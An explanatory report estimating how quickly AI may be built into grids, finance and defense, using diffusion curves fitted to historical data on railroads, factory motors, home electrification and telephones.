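# How fast AI may be built into power grids, finance and defense: evidence from railroads, electrification and telephones

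## What it means for AI to be built into a critical system

Power companies, banks and armed forces have begun to run parts of their work with artificial intelligence (AI), computer programs that learn from data to forecast, classify, write or act. Some of that work is clerical, and some is close to the systems that deliver electricity, move money or aim weapons. Nobody knows yet whether AI will be built deeply into these systems within a few years or only over several decades. The pace determines how long the people who oversee them have to learn what can go wrong and write rules for it. Economists and engineers have studied the same question for older technologies, including railroads, electric power and telephones, and their measurements are some of the best evidence on how quickly a society adopts a large new technology.

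On September 17, 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission, which regulates power, gas and water utilities, voted to make them report twice a year on their use of AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in 60 days. Utilities in the state already used AI for inspections, managing outages and customer service. The requirement suggests that the commission did not have a full account of how they were using it.

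### Diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. People often confuse it with two earlier stages, invention and innovation. Grübler's *Time for a Change* (1996) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in defining invention as the first demonstration that a thing can work and innovation as its first commercial use. These stages can be many years apart. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago proved in 1942 that people could control a nuclear chain reaction, but it took sixteen more years for a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to sell electricity from one. By the mid-1990s, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 percent of the electricity in the United States.

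An analysis of several hundred major innovations, cited by Grübler, found that first commercial use typically came fifteen to forty years after invention. Most inventions never reach commercial use. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing sparks and starting fires. None of the devices solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam.

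AI in grids, finance and defense has passed the first two stages, since products exist and organizations pay for them. Laboratory results and vendors' announcements of first customers are therefore poor measures of how widely power grids use AI. A better measure is the share of grid operators that use it each year, out of all those that could. For most technologies, this share follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

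When a technology spreads, the knowledge and organization that people need to use it have to spread too. Grübler counts these as part of the technology, since a car is of little use where nobody can drive. In a control room, they would include training, written procedures and some agreement about who is responsible for a mistake when the software was wrong. A company can buy the software in an afternoon, but the rest takes longer, and each organization has to do much of it for itself.

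### Critical systems

In this report, a critical system is one whose failure would quickly harm many people. The nearest U.S. legal term, "critical infrastructure", is broader. It covers systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this definition to a law that Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that is still in force. Federal agencies now organize their work on critical infrastructure into 16 sectors.

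Such a broad definition has proved hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's own inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top category. The words "quickly" and "many people" limit what counts as critical, excluding a water park but clearly including a regional grid.

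This report uses the power grid, finance and defense as its cases. Almost everything else runs on electricity, and a blackout does damage within hours. Similarly, firms and households that cannot pay or be paid soon stop functioning normally. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a literature survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists energy and financial services among the sectors whose disruption would do wide harm. It adds that such systems depend heavily on one another, contain a good deal of old equipment and tolerate little failure. These conditions should make their operators slow to accept a new component.

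Defense belongs in this report partly because the stakes include deaths in combat and partly because the idea of critical infrastructure began in military thinking. Between the two world wars, American and British military theorists speculated that long-range bombing of an enemy's industry might win a war with relatively few resources. In the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the few plants and systems whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had trouble finding them because that economy withstood many successful strikes.

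The three cases also differ in who oversees them. Private companies own much of American infrastructure, and public agencies regulate it, often without knowing everything the owners have installed. In defense, the government buys the systems, uses them and oversees them.

### Depth of integration

"The utility uses AI" can mean almost anything. Depth of integration is how much a system relies on AI, and four levels are enough to sort most cases:

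1. **Office aid.** AI helps staff with paperwork and has no part in running the system. An engineer asks a chatbot to tidy up a maintenance report.
2. **Advice to operators.** AI gives information or a recommendation to the person who runs the system, and that person decides what to do. A grid dispatcher looks at a machine-made forecast of tomorrow evening's demand.
3. **Action after human approval.** AI prepares a particular action, which goes ahead once somebody agrees to it. A bank's software picks out a suspicious transfer and proposes to block it, and an employee clicks to confirm.
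4. **Action without prior approval.** AI acts, and people find out afterwards if they find out at all. Fraud software declines a card at a shop counter before anyone at the bank has seen the payment.

We devised this scale only to make a grid, a bank and an army comparable. It does not come from a regulator or standards body, and it should be used with some care.

Levels apply to individual tasks rather than whole organizations. A utility may let software answer customers unsupervised (the fourth level) but keep it out of the control room. The same software can also be at different levels depending on how it is used. A demand forecast is advice as long as a dispatcher reads it. If the utility feeds the same forecast directly into the program that starts and stops power plants, that use is at the fourth level, even though the model hasn't changed.

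The fourth level removes only prior human approval, so people may still review what happened, reverse it or switch the system off. A declined card payment can be reversed with an apology and perhaps the loss of a sale, but nobody can reverse the firing of a missile. Depth therefore measures reliance on AI, while danger also depends on the action. At the second level, the operator still has to work out an action and carry it out, whereas at the third the operator only approves or rejects what the system proposes. If the proposals come every few seconds, that approval may not mean much, and the system is closer to the fourth level than its documentation suggests.

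Automation is much older than AI. For generations, protective relays have opened circuit breakers (the heavy switches that cut a faulty line out of the grid) without human approval, following fixed rules that an engineer set and can check. Handing such decisions to models that have learned their behavior from data is new, and these models are harder to check than fixed rules. The New York commission evidently thinks the kind of model matters too, since utilities must state whether each system is classical machine learning, which typically predicts or classifies, or generative AI, which produces text and other content.

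Most publicly documented grid examples belong to the second level. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives operators real-time recommendations when they have to respond fast to changes in demand or generation. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time under its Genesis Mission program. This evidence varies in strength, since Wilden describes tools in use, the ERCOT paper focuses on what such tools can do, and the federal funding shows only what the department hopes for.

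### Breadth of adoption

Breadth of adoption is the share of organizations or people that use a technology at all. Judging how far AI has entered a critical system requires measuring breadth and depth separately, because one can be near its maximum while the other is near zero.

A utility where all 5,000 employees use a chatbot for letters and summaries has a breadth of 100 percent. If no AI operates its breakers, its grid would run as before without the chatbot. Another utility might have a breadth of a fraction of one percent, with only a dozen people working with AI, but use a program that opens and closes breakers by itself during storms. A fault in that program could black out a city. Both utilities would answer "yes" to a survey that asks companies whether they use AI.

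The first utility resembles what researchers have found. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI tools without the organization's permission. At 26 of the 27 operators, interviewees said this was common. One guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it, and another admitted preparing a technical report that way. Staff used the tools conversationally and read the answers themselves. The researchers found no evidence of shadow AI in safety-critical work, or of agentic AI, meaning programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own.

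That use is very widespread, but it is at or close to the shallowest level. The study's figure of 80 or 90 percent is one manager's impression, and managers may not know what happens at the front line. More important, the interviews on this point covered only unsanctioned use, so they cannot show what forecasting or control software the same companies had officially bought and installed.

The distinction between breadth and depth also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims. Thapa and colleagues write that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance methods are maturing. These methods are the testing and checking that justify confidence in a system. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, largely the same group of researchers, write that formal adoption remains cautious and tightly controlled. The claims can both be true if breadth is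 increasing quickly, much of it informally, while depth increases only as fast as the approval process allows. The Australian interviews are consistent with this explanation, but they are too few and too narrow in subject to establish it.

### The oversight window

The oversight window is the only period in a technology's spread when regulators and operators know what risks to look for and can still act on them usefully. It runs from when the risks become visible in use until everyone depends on the technology and changing it costs more than people will pay.

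People can spot the risks of an AI system only if they can see what it did, and an expert whom Wilden quotes doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what a system had read, what it had done and why. Outputs that nobody can audit are also one of the things holding back wider use. Poor records may therefore delay both when the risks become visible and when AI becomes widely used, and it is not clear which delay is longer.

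AI in a critical system gradually becomes harder to remove as staff forget how to do the job by hand, contracts run on and other software comes to rely on its outputs. Railroads are a much older example of this. Grübler suspects that the standard gauge, the distance between the rails, was never the best choice, but once it had prevailed, the cost of changing it was enormous. New York's regulators had a similar concern when they cited a "growing dependency" on AI among utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). A utility could still give up the uses they have named so far (inspections, outages and customer service) without rebuilding its control room.

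One of the Australian operators seems to have acted in time. It was the only one of the 27 to report no shadow AI, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Elsewhere, informal use began before the approved tools arrived and continued afterward. This is one company's account of itself, and it covers about the shallowest kind of AI use, but it suggests how little time there can be to act when a technology needs only a web browser. If a fault appears only once a system is in use everywhere, there is never an easy time to correct it.

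### Why compare AI with railroads, electricity and telephones

Railroads, electric power and telephones all began as novelties and became systems whose failure hurt people who had never chosen to depend on them. They spread long enough ago for researchers to trace their adoption from the beginning until growth slowed, which researchers cannot yet do for AI. Besides buying the technology, companies had to reorganize their work, and governments had to decide what to permit.

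Railroads and telephones may be a bad guide to how fast AI will spread, because railroad companies had to lay track and telephone companies had to string wire, while AI is software that runs on existing computers and networks. Grübler's figures lend this objection some support. American railroads took 55 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of their final length. By the same measure, cars replaced horses on American roads in 12 years, and catalytic converters, a part that manufacturers add to cars, also took 12. Grübler's explanation is that horses and cars both wear out after ten or twelve years, so owners were due to replace them anyway. If so, the life of existing equipment would limit how fast a new technology spreads, and grid equipment lasts much longer than horses or cars.

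Another of Grübler's examples is evidence against the objection. England introduced the postage stamp in 1840. A stamp needs a post office but no new network, yet stamps took nearly fifty years to reach all 37 states in a sample from Europe and the Americas. News and officials traveled slowly then, so there is no reason to expect AI to follow the same timetable. Whether AI spreads by different rules from earlier technologies is disputed. The objection is strong for shallow uses such as a chatbot on an engineer's desk, which needs only the existing network. It is much weaker for deep ones such as a program that opens breakers, because the utility must first change its procedures, its training and quite possibly its license conditions.

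## How logistic and substitution curves measure the spread of a technology

The 55 years that American railroads took to spread and the 12 years that cars took to replace horses both come from fitting an S-shaped curve to historical records. The railroad calculation requires knowing or estimating the network's final length, for example to find when it passed 10 percent of that length. The car calculation needs no such estimate, because the natural measure is cars' share of cars and horses combined, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

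### The logistic curve

The logistic curve describes growth that depends on both how many have adopted a technology and how many have not. This growth is usually compared to the spread of a contagious disease. *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development* (Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, 1996) lists the assumptions behind the comparison. The population stays the same size, and any two members are equally likely to meet. Each meeting between an adopter and a non-adopter has the same chance of passing the technology on, and no adopter gives it up. New adoptions in any short period are then proportional to the number of adopters multiplied by the number of non-adopters. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few adopters to copy, fastest when half the population has adopted, and slow again when few non-adopters remain.

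Banks and power companies do not meet at random, and some of them abandon software that they have bought. The curve often fits anyway. Pierre-François Verhulst proposed it in 1838 for human populations, and with y for the level of adoption in year t it reads:

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the saturation level, t₀ is the midpoint, and b sets how steep the curve is. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where y rises by bK/4 a year. The curve is symmetrical about the midpoint, so the climb from 10 to 50 percent of K takes as long as the climb from 50 to 90 percent.

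Rearranging the equation turns the S into a straight line:

ln(y / (K − y)) = b(t − t₀)

The fraction on the left is the adoption achieved divided by the adoption still to come. When y is a share of a market, this fraction is the odds and its logarithm is the log odds. A researcher who knows K can plot the log odds against the year and fit a straight line to the points. The slope is b, and the line crosses zero at the midpoint. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the same transformation to technologies for generating power.

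The diffusion time, Δt, follows from the straight line. When adoption is at 10 percent of K, the fraction is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. At 90 percent it is 9. The log odds therefore have to rise from −ln 9 to ln 9, a distance of 2 ln 9, which equals ln 81. Since they rise by b each year:

Δt = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

If the log odds rise by 0.1 a year, the diffusion time is 44 years, and if they rise by 0.2 a year, it is 22. Diffusion time covers only the climb from 10 to 90 percent, so it leaves out the slow beginning. On a logistic curve, going from 1 to 10 percent takes a little over half as long as going from 10 to 90 percent, so a technology with a diffusion time of 30 years takes about 16 years to get from 1 to 10 percent.

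### Replacement and the Fisher-Pry model

Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, found that K is the most sensitive of the three parameters to changes in the data, which is one reason forecasts of unfinished growth go wrong. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry avoided this problem in 1971 by measuring only how far one technology had replaced another.

Their model rests on three assumptions. First, the old and new technologies compete to meet the same need. Second, once the new one has taken a few percent of the market, it goes on to take all of it. Third, the new technology's proportional growth depends on how much of the market the old one still holds. A newcomer with 2 percent of the market therefore grows at nearly its full rate b, while one with 80 percent grows at a fifth of that rate. Together they give a logistic curve for the new technology's share, F:

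ln(F / (1 − F)) = b(t − t₀)

This is the straight line again, with K equal to 1, or 100 percent. Only the slope and the midpoint remain to estimate.

Shares also tend to change more smoothly than total production, which many outside influences, often unknown, can disturb (Peterka 1977, *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*). Peterka derived the curve from producers' finances, assuming that an established technology has to pay for its own growth. The market price drops out of the equations for shares because all the competitors sell at that price. Outside events can still disturb shares, however. Among the 17 replacements that Fisher and Pry fitted, the points furthest from the curve are for synthetic rubber, which grew unusually fast in the Second World War because of a large effort to support it.

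Peterka lists a "takeover time", the same as Δt, for each of the 17 substitutions. It was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and 10.5 years for basic oxygen furnaces replacing open hearths in steelmaking. The list also includes plastic replacing metal in cars, with a midpoint of 1981. That date was a forecast when Fisher and Pry published, and cars are still mostly metal.

The plastic car shows how much the forecast depends on the second assumption. No share can exceed 100 percent, but that does not mean the new technology will reach it. A. W. Blackman later modified the model to allow a ceiling below 100 percent, which brings back the need to estimate K. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka judge that both the Fisher-Pry and Blackman models give forecasts that are too high.

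### More than two competitors

With three or more technologies in a market, the ones in the middle of the sequence rise and then fall, and no single logistic curve can do both. This was the difficulty with energy, where oil was displacing coal while natural gas was growing behind it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, extended the Fisher-Pry model to handle it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Each technology passes through growth, saturation and decline, and the calculation runs as follows:

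1. Rank the technologies by when they entered the market.
2. Fit a logistic curve to the share of every technology that is growing or declining steadily.
3. Find the oldest technology that is still growing. This is the saturating one, and its share is whatever the others leave over.
4. Follow the log odds of that leftover share as they flatten, peak and turn down. Saturation ends when the ratio of the line's curvature to its slope reaches a minimum. From that point the technology declines along a logistic curve that continues with the same slope.
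5. Treat the next-oldest growing technology as the saturating one, and repeat until only the newest is left.

Suppose coal has declined to 30 percent of the energy market, gas has grown to 20 percent and nuclear power to 5 percent. Oil's share is then the remaining 45 percent, whatever its own earlier trend. If some years later coal is at 25 percent, gas at 27 and nuclear power at 8, oil's share has begun to fall and is now 40 percent, because the other three add up to more than before.

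Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that only one technology saturates at a time and that newcomers don't affect technologies already in decline. They chose the rule for when saturation ends because it worked in a number of cases, without a deeper theory to support it. They tried the method on about 300 examples and found that it fitted all of them well. These fits are good evidence that the method can describe past data, but much weaker evidence that its assumptions are true.

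They also warned against fitting a line to only the first few points. A new technology often starts very fast on outside money, which they called an "investment in faith", and then slows once it has to support itself, usually by the time it has 2 or 3 percent of the market. The line would therefore be too steep and the estimated diffusion time too short. Natural gas kept its early pace up to about 10 percent, possibly because it could use existing distribution pipes. The model also cannot predict a technology that has not yet entered the market.

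Marchetti and Nakicenovic measured speed by the time a technology takes to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market. On a logistic curve, this is about 5 percent longer than Δt, the time from 10 to 90 percent. Their figure of roughly 100 years for a new energy source worldwide therefore corresponds to a Δt of about 96 years.

### Gompertz and Bass curves

The Gompertz curve is an S that leans to one side. It began in 1825 as Benjamin Gompertz's law of how death rates rise with age, according to *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, and insurers soon took it up. Its equation is:

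y = K e^(−e^(−b(t − t₀)))

A Gompertz curve grows fastest when adoption reaches K/e, about 37 percent of saturation, compared with 50 percent on the logistic. Its diffusion time, from 10 to 90 percent of saturation, is about 3.08/b. With a diffusion time of 30 years, a Gompertz curve goes from 10 to 50 percent in about 12 years and from 50 to 90 percent in another 18, while a logistic takes 15 years for each half. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, consider the Gompertz curve suitable for technologies that spread rapidly at first and meet resistance later. Grübler, however, argues that lopsided data usually indicate that a third technology has entered the market, in which case a model with several competitors is the right one.

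The Bass curve differs in how it begins. Frank Bass proposed it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven consumer products. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought, then:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The parameter q measures imitation and works like b in the logistic, while p measures how readily people buy without copying anyone. A logistic curve must start with some adopters, because otherwise there is nobody to imitate. The Bass curve can start from zero on the day of launch, so a company can use it to estimate that sales will peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years later. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, the peak comes after nine years, when about 49 percent of eventual buyers have bought.

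The Bass curve's extra parameter, p, matters less once adoption is well under way. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) reports a fit to home solar installations from June 2016 onward in which p was indistinguishable from zero, and the logistic and Bass curves described the growth equally well. p might matter a good deal more in an industry with few members and a strong regulator, because one order could start adoption without any imitation.

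### Electric motors in American factories

American factories around 1900 ran mostly on prime movers, meaning steam engines, water wheels and other machines that produce motion on the spot. Electric motors replaced them over the next thirty years. *Power in manufacturing*, a table by Atack and Bateman in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists the horsepower of both. The motors' share is their horsepower divided by the total, and the last two columns show logistic curves fitted to that share with K at 100 percent.

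| Year | Motors (thousand hp) | Total (thousand hp) | Motors' share | Log odds | Curve fitted to 1899–1929 | Curve fitted to 1899–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | 9,811 | 4.8% | −2.98 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 1904 | 1,517 | 13,033 | 11.6% | −2.03 | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,062 | 25.4% | −1.08 | 21.4% | 23.0% |
| 1914 | 8,392 | 21,565 | 38.9% | −0.45 | 36.1% | 41.2% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 28,397 | 55.0% | 0.20 | 54.0% | 62.2% |
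| 1925 | 25,092 | 34,359 | 73.0% | 1.00 | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| 1927 | 29,153 | 37,126 | 78.5% | 1.30 | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 41,122 | 82.3% | 1.54 | 83.5% | 90.1% |

The log odds for 1899 are ln(475/9,336), or −2.98, and the other years follow the same way. The least-squares line through all eight points has a slope of 0.146 a year. Dividing 4.39 by that slope gives a diffusion time of 30 years, and the line crosses zero at the end of 1917, so the midpoint is about 1918. Atack and Bateman give a second set of figures for 1899, in which motors had a 4.5 percent share, but using it changes the diffusion time by only a few months.

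The line accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the log odds, but almost any smooth curve will closely fit a series that only rises. The log-odds scale also gives more weight to errors at small shares, so a miss of one percentage point in 1899 counts for about as much as a miss of four points in 1909.

The same calculation using only data up to 1914 gives a slope of 0.171, a diffusion time of 26 years and a midpoint of 1916. That curve puts motors at 90 percent of horsepower in 1929. The actual share that year was 82 percent, which the curve reaches in 1925, four years too early.

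The error came from a slowdown. The log odds rose by 0.19 a year between 1899 and 1909, which corresponds to a diffusion time of 23 years, but by only 0.13 a year over the next two decades, which corresponds to 34 years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic describe a similar early slowdown, but at a market share of 2 or 3 percent, whereas motors already had about a quarter of the market. The data to 1914 also end before the midpoint of the curve, and *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) argues that a logistic's timescale cannot be determined without observations from after the midpoint.

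A Gompertz curve fitted to the same four points gives a diffusion time of 39 years and a share of only 75 percent in 1929. These estimates are almost as far off as the logistic's, in the opposite direction, even though the Gompertz curve fits the four points slightly better. With all eight points, the two curves fit equally well. For someone making the estimate in 1914, the choice of curve alone would have changed the diffusion time by 13 years, and the data gave no good reason to prefer the curve that turned out closer.

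The 100 percent ceiling was doubtful too. Motors accounted for 89.8 percent of horsepower in 1939, but the curve fitted to all eight points gives nearly 96 percent. Their share then fell to 84.6 percent in 1954 and 83.7 percent in 1962. If the ceiling, K, is 90 percent instead, the diffusion time for 1899 to 1929 drops from 30 years to 26.

Part of this may be due to how the table counts. Its total consists of prime movers plus motors that ran on purchased electricity. The total leaves out motors that ran on a factory's own generator, because it already includes the engine that drove the generator. The table still counts those motors in its figure for motors, so the ratio of motors to the total is not strictly a share. Counting only motors on purchased power gives a true share, which rose much more slowly, from 1.8 percent in 1899 to 53 percent in 1929 and 70 percent in 1962, when it was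 still rising.

Steam and water power lost most of their share of factory horsepower between 1899 and 1929, even though their capacity grew. Factories had 19.3 million horsepower of prime movers in 1929, twice as much as in 1899, but total horsepower had grown more than fourfold.

### What a fitted curve leaves unexplained

Grübler uses these curves to organize long historical records and says they give no insight into causes. One reason is that different causes lead to the same equation. Contagion leads to it under Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka's four conditions. Learning does too, since psychologists have found that a person's gain from each attempt is proportional to what the person already knows multiplied by what is left to learn. Peterka derived the equation from the flow of capital, without assuming any imitation.

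A good fit therefore cannot show which of these caused the spread, though the answer matters to anyone who wants to change the pace. If companies adopt a technology because they see others using it, a few public demonstrations might speed up adoption. If they are waiting until they can pay for it out of earnings, cheap loans will help a lot and demonstrations will do little.

The factory figures also don't show how the motors were used. At first, a large motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Later, as *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* recounts, factories gave each group of machines a shorter shaft and a smaller motor, and eventually each machine had its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, credits the whole shift with letting industry get more output from the same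 capital and labor. A hundred horsepower of motors counts the same whether it turns an old shaft or is spread among fifty machines, so motors could have reached 82 percent of the total even if every factory had stopped at the first step. Horsepower figures also don't explain why the shift took decades, which depended on costs and buildings.

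## How long railroads, electric power and telephones took to spread

Electric motors had a diffusion time of about 30 years in American factories. Railroad companies took nearly twice as long to build out their lines, and homes got electricity somewhat more slowly than factories got motors. Telephone adoption in American homes didn't follow a single curve, because many families gave up their phones in the early 1930s. Some of these differences are real, but others come from what researchers counted, such as miles of track, wired homes or messages sent.

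### Railroads

Grübler measured railroads by the length of line in each country. The American network has a midpoint of 1891 and a diffusion time of 54.5 years, so the fitted curve passes 10 percent of its estimated final length in about 1864 and 90 percent in about 1918. The first line opened around 1830, so the diffusion time leaves out more than thirty years of earlier construction. The network stopped growing in 1929 at about 300,000 miles, 8 percent short of the estimated final length.

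Most other industrial countries took about as long. The diffusion time was 57.0 years in Germany, 56.6 in Britain, 51.8 in Austria-Hungary and 47.1 in France. Tsarist Russia was much faster, at 37.4 years. The diffusion time for the whole world was about 57 years, with a midpoint of 1893.

Grübler also reports when each of 40 countries began building railroads. These starting dates form an S-curve with a diffusion time of 56 years, about 40 years ahead of the curve for track. By 1900, nearly every country that would ever have a railroad had started one, but the world had laid a little over 60 percent of its eventual track. Counting countries with a railroad would have made the spread of railroads look decades further along than counting track.

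The British figure comes from a Gompertz curve, which fitted better than a logistic curve because the network grew unusually fast at first. Much of that early growth looks sudden only because official statistics covered public railways and left out the private rails on which mines had long used horses to haul coal. When Grübler added those lines, the early growth looked less sudden.

Most industrial countries finished building railroads at about the same time. The rail network peaked in length in 1928 in Britain, 1929 in the United States and 1933 in France. In Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia it peaked in 1913, before the First World War changed their borders. The world total has stayed at about 1.3 million kilometers since the 1930s because developing countries kept building while industrial countries closed lines (Grübler and Nakićenović, *Evolution of Transport Systems*, 1991). The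 Soviet Union was the main exception among industrial countries, doubling its network from about 71,000 kilometers in 1918 to 145,600 in 1986.

Railroad networks also shrank more slowly than they had grown, at least in the United States. American companies closed about 124,000 miles of railroad between 1929 and 1986, and Grübler's curve for the decline has a diffusion time of 116 years. Grübler calls this projection speculative because the network had not yet lost half its length.

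### Countries that started late

Canals give the clearest evidence that late starters catch up. England's canal age began in 1761, when the Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal to carry coal to Manchester, and English canals had a diffusion time of 84 years. The diffusion time was 41 years in France, which resumed building in earnest after the Napoleonic Wars, and 31 years in the United States, which had only about 50 kilometers of canal in 1794. All three networks stopped growing between about 1850 and 1870.

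The pattern is less regular for railroads. Russia started later than Britain and built much faster. So did countries on the edges of Europe, some of which began up to 50 years after England and still finished by the 1940s. But Germany also started after Britain and took just as long.

Countries that started building railroads later usually ended up with sparser networks. In the mid-1920s Britain had 16 kilometers of railroad for every 100 square kilometers of land, Germany had 12.2 and France 9.7. Even the European part of Russia had only about 1.5. Grübler found that the highest density any country reached fell steadily as the starting date got later. Japan was an exception, since it began in the 1870s and still built a network about as dense as those of Europe's industrial countries.

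Land area is a questionable measure of railroad coverage because it makes large, sparsely populated countries look poorly served. The United States had only 4.3 kilometers of railroad per 100 square kilometers but 38 kilometers per 10,000 people, more than four times Britain's 8.8. Britain, which started first, had less railroad per person than Germany or France. Rich countries had more railroad than poor countries by either measure. In 1925 the main industrial countries had 16.7 kilometers per 10,000 people, and the rest of the world had 3.7.

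Grübler offers two explanations. Late starters build faster because they can copy what the pioneers learned by trial and error. They also have less time to build, because governments and investors want to build each kind of network only until their interest moves to something newer. The second explanation fits the railroads' dates well, but a poor country might have built fewer lines no matter when it started.

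Grübler thought that cars were following the same pattern. The United States had adopted them first, followed by Britain and then Japan. In the mid-1990s there were almost 600 cars per thousand people in the United States, about 400 in Britain and about 300 in Japan. Car ownership was still growing, so this is weaker evidence than railroads and canals, which had finished expanding.

### Canals, surfaced roads and the telegraph

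In the United States, canals had a diffusion time of 31 years, railroads 55 and surfaced roads 64. Diffusion time measures how quickly a technology approaches its own limit, so a very large network can take longer to spread while adding far more miles each year. At their greatest length, the railroads were about 70 times as long as the canals had been, and by 1985 surfaced roads were more than ten times as long as the railroads had ever been. At the midpoints of the fitted curves, builders were adding about 150 miles of canal a year, 6,600 miles of railroad and 64,000 miles of surfaced road.

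The country already had 3.16 million miles of road in 1921, and by 1985 it had only 3.86 million. In between, highway departments mostly put hard surfaces on dirt roads. Surfacing began before cars were common, and by 1904 there were 154,000 miles of surfaced road but only 55,000 cars. Although most of the routes already existed, surfacing them took longer than building the railroads had.

Some networks also spread together. American telegraph lines spread on nearly the same schedule as the railroads, and oil pipelines spread with the roads. Railroads used the telegraph to direct trains, and telegraph companies could string their wires along the track. Any single diffusion time therefore calls for caution, because the spread of one technology may depend on another that a researcher has not counted.

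### Electricity in American homes

The first commercial central power station in the United States opened on September 4, 1882, on Pearl Street in New York. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, it had 59 customers after a month and more than 500 by 1884. In 1907, 25 years after the station opened, only 8 percent of American homes had electricity.

The share of homes with electricity then grew rapidly until the Depression, from 35 percent in 1920 to 68 percent in 1929, according to Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*. This study guide is a weak source, but its figures fit well with the shares of 8 percent in 1907 and 67 percent in 1932. The 1940 census, the first to ask about home lighting, found electric lights in 78.7 percent of occupied homes.

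A logistic curve fitted to these five shares, with a saturation level of 100 percent, has a midpoint of 1926 and a diffusion time of 37 years. A curve fitted only to the three shares up to 1929 has a diffusion time of 30 years, about the same as for factory motors, and predicts that 91 percent of homes would be on the grid by 1940. The Depression accounts for most of the difference, since the share of homes with electricity did not grow between 1929 and 1932.

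The national figure combines cities and farms, which got electricity at very different speeds. In 1932 more than 80 percent of city homes had electricity, compared with 11 percent of farm homes. Private utilities rarely ran a line more than a mile or two beyond a town, and they worked out how much profit each farm would bring before building. Because farms were far apart, a mile of wire might serve two or three customers, compared with a whole street in a city.

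In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed to build their own lines. The share of farms with electricity rose by about nine percentage points from 1920 to 1932 and by fourteen from 1932 to 1940, when it reached 25 percent.

The REA's contribution to this is harder to judge. On the log-odds scale, farm electrification advanced about as fast between 1932 and 1940 as it had between 1920 and 1932, so a fitted curve shows no visible change when the agency began work. The REA may have maintained the earlier pace after private companies had stopped building, or farms might have got electricity on the same schedule without it. The stall in the national figures after 1929 makes the first explanation more likely. A curve fitted to the farm shares for 1920 to 1940 has a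 diffusion time of 32 years and a midpoint of 1947. Both numbers are rough because the midpoint lies beyond the data.

Farm families did not always make much use of electricity once their houses were connected. Many farms needed an electric pump to have running water indoors, and 70 percent of farms still had no running water in the house in 1945, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture.

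Electricity use kept growing for decades after most homes had service. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* shows a nineteenfold increase in residential use, from 24 billion kilowatt-hours in 1940 to 453 billion in 1970. In 1940, 79 percent of homes already had electricity. Families first wired their homes for light and later bought refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners.

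Total electricity use did not follow a logistic curve either. On a logistic curve, annual percentage growth can only fall. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that national electricity use grew by 15.5 percent a year between 1902 and 1912, 4.6 percent a year in the 1930s and 8.1 percent a year in the 1950s. How long electricity took to spread to homes therefore gives little idea of when people came to depend on it heavily.

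### Telephones

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, six years before the Pearl Street station opened. By 1920 telephones and electricity had each reached 35 percent of American homes. By 1940 electricity was in 79 percent of homes and the telephone in only 37 percent.

In the household series of *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the share of homes with a telephone rose to about 42 percent in 1929, then fell during the Depression to 31 percent in 1933. It did not pass its 1929 level until the Second World War. About half of homes had a telephone in 1946, 62 percent in 1950 and 90 percent in 1970.

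A logistic curve can only rise, so it cannot show this fall. A line through the log odds for 1920 and 1940 gives a diffusion time of about a thousand years, while the same method gives about 50 years for 1950 and 1970. Both estimates are correct for their own dates, but neither describes the whole history.

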